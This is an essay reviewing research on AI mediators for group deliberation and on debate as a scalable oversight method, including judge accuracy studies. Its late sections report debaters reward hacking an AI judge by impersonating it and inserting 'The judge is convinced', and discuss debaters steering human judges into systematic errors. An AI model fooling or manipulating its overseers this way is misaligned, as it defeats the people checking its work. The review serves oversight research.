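A simple procedure finds such a statement. Suppose the machine drafts two versions of each statement, six drafts in all, and each neighbor in turn strikes out the remaining draft she likes least. The two who dislike A remove both versions of it. The other three remove both versions of C and the version of B they like less. The draft left is a version of B, whatever order the neighbors go in. For a large population, Chooi and colleagues would draw the drafts and the voters at random, and they prove how many draws are enough to come close to the ideal result.

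Tessler and colleagues had a good reason to choose the Schulze method. An LLM that writes 16 statements will probably repeat itself, and under this method near-identical drafts don't split the vote. But Chooi and colleagues point out a drawback. If the LLM writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the Schulze method treats the 99 almost as a single option, so the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto test, any minority larger than 1% of the group could block it. The veto test has its own weakness, because it gives power to whoever decides what the LLM tends to write. If most drafts were insulting, the minority would need to be much larger to block them.

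The practical difference may be small. Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on voters simulated by an LLM, and measured roughly what share of them one would have to ignore before nobody had grounds for a veto. On abortion, this share averaged 1.1% for the Schulze method, 0.1% for a veto-based rule and 6.1% for a statement chosen at random. An average can hide a few groups in which the minority does badly, and real people may disagree in ways that an LLM doesn't reproduce. The simulations also suggest that some form of voting is worth keeping. When all the simulated voters were conservative, an LLM that read their statements on abortion and wrote its own compromise did worse than a random choice.

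### Results with real groups

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for those statements being slightly longer.

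The machine had a modest advantage over amateur mediators, in a comparison that left out the critiques. A separate panel of 155 raters found its statements clearer and more informative than the amateurs'. Their ratings showed no detectable difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The critiques seem to have helped. In the main experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. The researchers ran another experiment to check whether people simply prefer whatever comes last, after they have put in more effort. Some of the later statements in this experiment ignored the critiques, and members ranked these below the statements that used the critiques.

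Members also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other. A 3–2 split scores 20 points (60% − 40%), and a 4–1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions.

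Agreement did not change in a control group of 372 people. The paper's summary says they exchanged views directly, but they only read and rated each other's written opinions. The machine's statements therefore brought people together more than reading each other's opinions did, but they might not do so more than a conversation would. An AI may not be necessary either, because in an exploratory analysis the researchers found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won.

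### The weight of the minority

A mediator could produce agreement by siding with the majority. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used software that turns text into numbers, and placed every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated the minority's weight, w, in each statement:

statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

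Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements was proportionate, at 0.29. After the critiques, it rose to 0.36. On a scale from −1 (the minority's position) to +1 (the majority's), this would be a small shift towards the minority, from 0.42 to 0.28.

The members' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in roughly 30% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. Dissenters could therefore have a disproportionate influence on the wording and still end up with fewer allies. The majority may have had better arguments, or some dissenters may have given in, and the weights don't show which. Chooi and colleagues also note that treatment that is fair on average may still be unfair in a particular group.

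### The virtual citizens' assembly

Tessler and colleagues also recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, income and region. They discussed nine questions in small groups over three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023, with the machine as mediator. Agreement rose again, and on some questions people in different groups shifted their views in the same direction, though views on Brexit did not change. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%, and for encouraging national pride from 42% to 57%.

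A political slant in the LLM could have caused these shifts. The researchers tested whether groups that saw more statements on one side moved further towards that side, and found no significant link. But the estimated link was positive and imprecise, so some influence remains possible. The shift on national pride at least suggests that the machine was not pushing everyone to the left.

The assembly omitted the fact-finding and expert testimony that real citizens' assemblies include. A participant who changed her mind about prisons had read statements based on the opinions of a few other people, who may have known no more about prisons than she did.

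### Whether anyone judged better

Endorsement and agreement can both rise without improving judgment. Suppose all five neighbors wrongly believe that a proposed rent cap would cover new buildings. The machine doesn't check facts, so it could write their mistake into a statement they all endorse. They would agree completely, but their beliefs would be no more accurate. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues acknowledges that the original design "deliberately bracketed" how well informed the opinions were and prioritized combining them fairly.

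The results are also hard to judge by coherence. A member who moves towards a compromise may have found a position that fits her values better, or she may only be accommodating the others. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%. In surveys, they often said they had learned about the issue and almost never reported unwanted pressure. That is encouraging, but they may not have noticed all the influence on them, since people who read ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem underestimated how much it affected their judgment.

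The machine may also flatter participants, because the researchers trained it to win approval, as companies do with chatbots. Its statement has to please several people who disagree, which is a safeguard an ordinary chatbot lacks, but vague wording can please them all. The statements were informative in groups of five, though Tessler and colleagues worry that larger groups might get short, bland ones.

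The Habermas Machine only partly meets the deliberative standard. Group members converged, as Democrats and Republicans did in Dallas, but they received no balanced briefings and never had to answer each other. They did at least have to consider wording that took their opponents' views into account.

### Trust, consensus and conversation

The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg questioned the results in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they argued that people may have trusted the machine because it seemed objective, and that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. If they took its compromise for a neutral calculation, they may have given it more weight than they would a neighbor's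 proposal.

This is plausible, but in several experiments on moral advice and personal conflicts, people were influenced about as much by a source they believed was AI as by one they believed was human. Researchers could settle the question for group statements by giving members the same text and randomly telling them that a person or a machine wrote it. Tessler and colleagues discuss the opposite danger, that people will distrust a fair result because an algorithm produced it. They suggest showing members how the machine predicted their rankings and letting them correct it, which should reduce both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust.

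Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the machine's goal of producing agreement. The machine always has to produce a statement, so it can't conclude that the two sides are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández argues that this misreads Habermas, who held that people in a discussion must be open to agreement but don't have to reach it. Members also contribute only by writing and ranking in private, so nobody has to defend a view against someone who rejects it.

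In reply to the first point, Tessler and colleagues say that common ground can include an agreed account of a disagreement, such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y." Such a statement could be very useful to the five neighbors because it would show the city exactly what they still dispute. The machine could certainly write one, but it is less clear whether it would do so often enough, because its training rewards endorsement and the statements in the experiments typically expressed shared values. But Palomo Hernández goes too far in claiming that the machine treats its statement as closed to further debate, since its designers present the statements as proposals that people can revise or reject.

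The second point, about private participation, is harder to answer. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that much of the work of democracy happens through friction between people, and that the researchers never measured whether group members came to respect or understand each other. In Dallas, supporters of the two parties felt much warmer towards each other after a weekend of talking. A group statement seems unlikely to have the same effect, since members never meet the people whose opinions went into it.

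Private participation also lets a shy member write as much as a confident one and keeps anyone from dismissing a proposal because of who made it. Tessler and colleagues admit that their method gives up trust and empathy, but reply that face-to-face meetings leave out almost everyone a decision affects. They say researchers still have to find out whether people will stand by an agreement reached without personal contact.

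Politics also involves organized groups that want to win. Farrell and Han argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* that deliberative approaches to AI tend to overlook this conflict. The machine relies on people reporting their opinions sincerely, and participants in a paid experiment have little reason to do otherwise. If a real rent law depended on the result, a landlords' association could coach its members on what to write. The machine combines rankings instead of scores, so people gain nothing directly by exaggerating how much they dislike a draft. But exaggerating their written opinions could still change what the LLM drafts.

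### From five people to a thousand

The strongest argument for an AI mediator is that it could serve groups too large for any human mediator. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five, but they suggest a way to include 1,000 residents, who would form 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then look for common ground among the tables in each of ten clusters, and then among the clusters. Residents could read the statements at every level, which would make the process easier to check than a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

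This plan makes the voting rule more important. If a bare majority can prevail at each level, a faction needs only six people at six tables in six clusters:

6 × 6 × 6 = 216

In the worst case, 216 residents could outvote the other 784. Random seating would make this very unlikely, but something like it might happen if people chose their own tables. A rule that lets minorities block statements would offer some protection at each level.

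Residents would also need to know that the final statement reflects what people wrote, not opinions the LLM invented. Tessler and colleagues suggest that other AI systems could criticize the statement or debate its accuracy, an approach researchers have also proposed for supervising AI in general.

### Tools that leave more of the work to people

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, distinguish AI that finds agreement among people's own statements from AI that writes the agreement for them. They prefer the first because it leaves the reasoning to the participants. An example of the first kind is Pol.is, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's, while software groups the voters and shows where the groups agree. A rent discussion on Pol.is might show that tenants and landlords both support a statement one of them wrote proposing an exemption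 for new buildings.

Enríquez and colleagues review several trials of more modest help than the Habermas Machine gives. In a 2025 trial on adhocracy+, a German-built participation platform, a tool that recommended other people's comments increased participation and raised users' ratings of the quality of the deliberation. In another trial, people who saw accurate charts of what others believed were more likely to reach agreement across party lines. In an earlier experiment, an LLM suggested politer wording to people arguing about politics, which improved their conversations without changing their views on policy.

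A 2025 experiment by Enríquez comes closer to measuring how people reason. Much like the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed, an LLM asked participants to spell out the arguments for their own position and added no information. Participants became less extreme and more willing to cooperate with the other party, and they felt as much in control as people in the comparison conditions. But their arguments did not get better. The change seems to have come from considering other people's perspectives, which is a gain in impartiality if it lasts. Becoming less extreme is not a gain in itself, since the moderate position on a question may be wrong.

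Enríquez and colleagues list better measures, such as an index that scores the quality of what people say in a discussion and tests of how much participants know afterwards. Researchers could use these with the Habermas Machine to find out whether members' critiques give better reasons in the third discussion than in the first.

DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* judges tools by something close to retained skill. It describes seven "deliberative muscles", including reasoning, dialogue and the ability to tolerate conflict, which people build by using them. On this view, a good tool is like an abacus, because people who have trained with one can still do arithmetic without it. Translation and transcription tools take away almost no practice, but having a tool make sense of the discussion for participants removes much of what they came to do.

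By this standard, the Habermas Machine probably helps with some skills and not others. Its users practice stating an opinion and criticizing a text, but not listening to an angry neighbor or wording a compromise. This is a guess, and DemocracyNext acknowledges that many tools have not been tested this way. In a fair trial, some groups would use the machine several times, others would talk with a human facilitator, and all of them would then try to settle a new question without help.

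### Sending an AI representative

The machine still requires people to read and write for 15 minutes per question. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that removes this requirement. An AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It then joins discussions on her behalf, sometimes without her knowledge. In each discussion, the agent writes an opinion, ranks the group statements that other agents have proposed and may propose one itself. The site uses the Schulze method to pick a winning statement from the rankings. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

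The opinions that agents wrote for their users were not very distinctive. Opinions in the same discussion had an average similarity of 0.75 (where 1 means identical) when agents wrote from their notes alone, and 0.65 when they had first interviewed their users on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. The 0.65 figure comes from only 33 opinions, and users who agree to an interview may have more unusual views. But the pattern suggests that the LLM's default tendencies filled gaps in its information about users. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive.

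Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email highlights the action most likely to misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but some may not have read what their agent wrote. The site also could not distinguish between users correcting an agent's mistake and users changing their minds.

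The winning statements also tended to be vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement and had two LLMs judge the results. The site's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents, but they scored only about 2 out of 5 for giving policymakers something to act on. Statements from an LLM instructed to be specific scored between 3 and 4. The two judges disagreed sharply about how well these statements represented the agents, so it is unclear how much less representative a more specific statement has to be.

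Low and colleagues cite earlier work in which the target for such agents is that the group reaches the same outcome as it would have if the people had taken part themselves. This is demanding because taking part can change people's minds. A tenant who favors capping all rents might change hers after hearing from a neighbor who can't find a flat. To represent her faithfully, her agent would have to predict that change, but its notes record only what she thinks now. Even if it did so correctly, the tenant herself would not have heard the neighbor's story or had any reason to reconsider. She might learn something by reading the final statement, but Low and colleagues leave open whether users' own views change at all.

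## Debating AI advisers and the human overseer

A tenant can correct an AI agent that misstates her views on rent because she knows what she thinks, but the people who train AI systems often have to judge work they can't check. In one common method, raters compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. If they prefer a fluent but mistaken summary of housing law to a clumsy, correct one, the model becomes more likely to write fluent summaries that are wrong. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgment enters every stage of this process, from choosing training data to supervising finished systems at work. They think researchers have paid too little attention to the weaknesses of that judgment, which include bias, limited attention, lack of expertise and disagreement about values.

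Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a person, called the judge.

### How a debate could expose a lie

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards only the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

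"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise the most damaging objection.

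A mathematical example shows how powerful debate could be. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below one billion, which is too many for the judge to count. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong, and Bob identifies a wrong one. Alice then splits that count in the same way. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime. In theory, with perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

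Few real arguments can be reduced to one simple check, and early experiments on debate gave mixed results. In most of them, the judge answered questions about a short story that only the debaters could read. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer such questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had more success with debaters who could quote the story. Judges did better than in a consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who judged debates between LLMs got up to 88% of the answers right. But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found less consistent benefits in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which used weak LLMs as judges. On tasks with no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting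 the judge answer alone.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Overseers often have opinions about the questions they judge, whereas people are unlikely to have strong feelings about a story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore recruited as judges 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

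Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an answer the researchers had picked at random. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Judges with mainstream views ended up 15 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and skeptics about 5 points more, a gap that chance could explain. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that it helped mainstream judges most. The groups differed in their response to the consultant, which made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics, if anything, more accurate, but this difference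 is not statistically clear (p = 0.13).

Judges who began at least 70% sure of a wrong answer still switched to the right one in a third of debates. This is encouraging given the experiments on motivated reasoning, but these judges switched at least as often after consultancies. All 896 sessions came from the same 68 people, so they provide less independent evidence than 896 sessions with different people would.

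### When a single adviser helps

The consultant did not fail because judges ignored it. In 223 sessions it argued against the judge's first answer. Since each claim was either true or false, exactly one of them was right:

| Who was right at first | Sessions | Judges who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| The consultant | 83 | 74.7% |
| The judge | 140 | 50.7% |

The consultant corrected 62 judges and misled 71. Judges did respond to reasons, because they gave in more often when the consultant was right. But they gave in too often when it was wrong, and it was wrong more often. If the consultant is right in a share *f* of disagreements, its advice helps on balance only when

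*f* × 74.7 > (1 − *f*) × 50.7

*f* > 50.7 / (74.7 + 50.7) = 40.4%

The actual share was 83 out of 223, or 37%. An adviser that picks its side at random will be right in disagreements about as often as the judge is wrong, so the same consultant would have helped people who started out knowing less about COVID-19.

### Knowing how sure to be

An overseer also needs to know how far to trust her own verdict. A well-calibrated judge is right about 70% of the time when she is 70% sure. The Brier score measures calibration and accuracy together. For each verdict, take the judge's confidence as a number from 0 to 1, subtract 1 if she was right or 0 if she was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better:

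90% sure and right: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01

90% sure and wrong: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Someone who gets seven claims out of ten right and is always 90% sure scores 0.25, the same as someone who tosses a coin and always says 50%. If the first person gave the same answers with 70% confidence, she would score 0.21.

Rahman and colleagues' judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. The consultancy judges were right 60% of the time but still did worse than the coin-tosser. If they had always said they were 60% sure, they would have scored 0.24, so they did worse mainly because their confidence was misplaced. The confidence scale may explain part of this, because a judge who marks her confidence as 20 probably means she is guessing, not that she is 80% sure she is wrong.

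Calibration matters for oversight because a model can exploit a judge who is confidently wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* argues that debate could remain useful on questions it can't settle, if judges recognize when they have learned little from a debate.

### Unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and bioprinted organs. They analyzed 507 human decisions, and each participant saw only one debate or consultancy. In one debate, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. Another copy argued that the government had only funded exploratory research and that supersonic flight had never worked reliably.

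Among the 92 people who judged the same claim before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 20.7% switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 4.4% did the reverse. Among the 80 people with a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 20.0% switched to the right answer and 22.5% to the wrong one. Confidence still rose by 16 points in the consultant group, compared with 10 points in the debate group.

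The 16-point gain in accuracy probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may be a return to normal. Two other groups also judged a debate before discussing it with others, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%.

Even 59% is low for questions that a search engine could answer in seconds. Participants had agreed not to look anything up, so a debater could deny the success of Concorde without being caught. In the original proposal, a debate continues until it reaches something the judge can check. Carro and colleagues tested a weaker version, in which the judge had to choose between two confident accounts of the facts.

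Carro and colleagues also had 89 people read a debate on one claim and then judge a related one, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. This resembles Hills's test of understanding, which requires a person to apply a reason to a similar case. Accuracy was 50.6% before reading the debate and 58.4% after, not a significant difference. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transferred, because people did about as well on the related claim as others did on the debated one. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from −15 to +13 points, so the comparison can't show whether any benefit transferred.

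### Votes and AI judges

Combining judges gave the best results. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, but the gain after the debate was two groups out of 72.

Much of the larger gain is arithmetic. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

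*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.59 this gives 63%, and at *p* = 0.48 it gives 47%. Voting moves accuracy further from 50%, whether it starts above or below. Debate helped by raising people's accuracy from below 50% to above it. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Judges' confidence also helped indicate whether they were right. Among judges who were at least 85% sure after a debate, 75% were right. An overseer could accept those verdicts and send the rest to someone else, though only about 28% of verdicts would meet that threshold.

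Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected AI stand-ins to judge most debates. Carro and colleagues' results give little support to this plan, because most of their AI judges gained little or nothing from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance, and that of the small open model Gemma fell from 72% to 48%. In Rahman and colleagues' earlier study of debates on COVID-19, by contrast, LLMs playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for humans. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks, and their AI judges probably knew most of the facts already.

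### A harder comparison

The consultant in the COVID-19 study was wrong half the time, so it was easy for debate to do better. If the judges had responded in the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, the study's rates imply that they would have been about as accurate as judges were with debate. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would have been right about 79% of the time, although they could have reached 90% by believing everything it told them.

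In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing oversight methods with this kind of adviser, which argues for the answer it considers correct. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, along with GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, people were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look into. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as confirmation. In a smaller experiment, an older model got 75% right on its own, people who chatted with it got 69%, and people who also saw a one-turn debate got 73%.

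Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which an oversight method had beaten such an adviser. That is a serious gap in the evidence, but the random consultant still has a purpose, because it stands in for a model that may be deceiving its overseer. Believing a model that is right 90% of the time works well on average but gives no protection in the other 10% of cases, which may be the ones that matter most.

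In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to get both benefits by dividing the work between people and an AI fact-checker. The AI was right about 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. It did worse than people on the sentences where its confidence was low, so they gave people only those. Showing raters the AI's search results and quotations raised their accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. A one-turn debate neither helped nor hurt. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used majority votes from raters who had seen the evidence. In a later round with more practiced raters, though, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less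 accurate.

Showing a rater evidence seems safer than giving them a verdict, because they can check the evidence themselves. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which reports tests with AI judges on code and logic, recommends checking whether a judge uses a critique to verify something or merely takes the critic's word. Most of the benefit in those tests came from the critic's first message, so a long exchange may not be necessary.

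### Questions where neither side is lying

All of these experiments used questions with a right answer. Carro and colleagues left out value questions because a change of mind on one would not show better judgment. When two sides debate whether a rent cap reduces building, one is probably defending a mistake that the other can expose. But both can tell the truth when they debate whether current tenants' security matters more than cheaper flats for newcomers, so neither side benefits from the fact that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

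In Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving describes broader hopes for debate. He connects it with reflective equilibrium because a good debate might approximate what a person would conclude after considering every argument. He mentions an experiment in which employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than those with black-sounding names, even though their résumés were identical. A debater could warn the judge to ignore the name. This would make the judge more impartial, and researchers could measure the improvement without an answer key by swapping the names.

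But the rules of debate fit value questions poorly. A debater who switches position loses, so neither side has a reason to propose the kind of compromise an AI mediator would. In an earlier study by Carro's group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used subjective questions and AI judges, models argued more persuasively for positions they already favored. If human judges respond as the AI judges did, the winner of a debate about rents would depend partly on values the model picked up in training, which are among the things an overseer is supposed to check.

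### Debaters trained to win

The debaters in both human studies were ordinary chatbots given instructions, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters to win. Such training could teach them to find better evidence or to manipulate the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) supports the first possibility. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found some of both. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task well. A model that argued alone before an AI judge learned to impersonate the judge and to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Training with an opponent reduced this kind of behavior. A weaker judge was easier to fool, but giving the first debater a rebuttal largely offset this.

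Nobody knows how well this carries over to people, who have different weaknesses. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because a debater can learn where they are, while random mistakes partly cancel out over many debates. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that even if people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly, trained debaters could still steer every debate into the remaining 1%.

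The post suggests letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge's answers on a small share of questions, say 1%. The claim then survives only if its defender has an argument that doesn't depend on any such small set of answers. Deciding which questions to count is difficult, because 1% of the questions people normally face could include nearly all the strange ones that trained debaters bring up. A commenter also asked how to measure the judge's error rate on questions without an answer key.

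Another proposed remedy is a diverse jury. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, which argues that jurors with different blind spots would be harder to exploit. Suppose a debater finds a misconception so common that each juror has only a 30% chance of judging correctly. A majority of three such jurors will be right 22% of the time, so adding similar jurors lowers accuracy. If two of the three come from groups that rarely share the misconception and are right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 50% of the time.

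The evidence for diverse juries comes from AI panels. In Carro and colleagues' study, discussion raised the accuracy of seven different AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Among the copies, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The judges on the diverse panels differed in both their models and the personal backgrounds they were told to adopt, so the study can't show which difference helped. It also did not vary the diversity of human juries.

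Juries pose a further problem on value questions, because their members may disagree without any of them being mistaken. Tenants and landlords could watch the same honest debate about a rent cap and reach opposite verdicts. Whoever decided how many of each to put on the jury would therefore largely determine what the AI learns.
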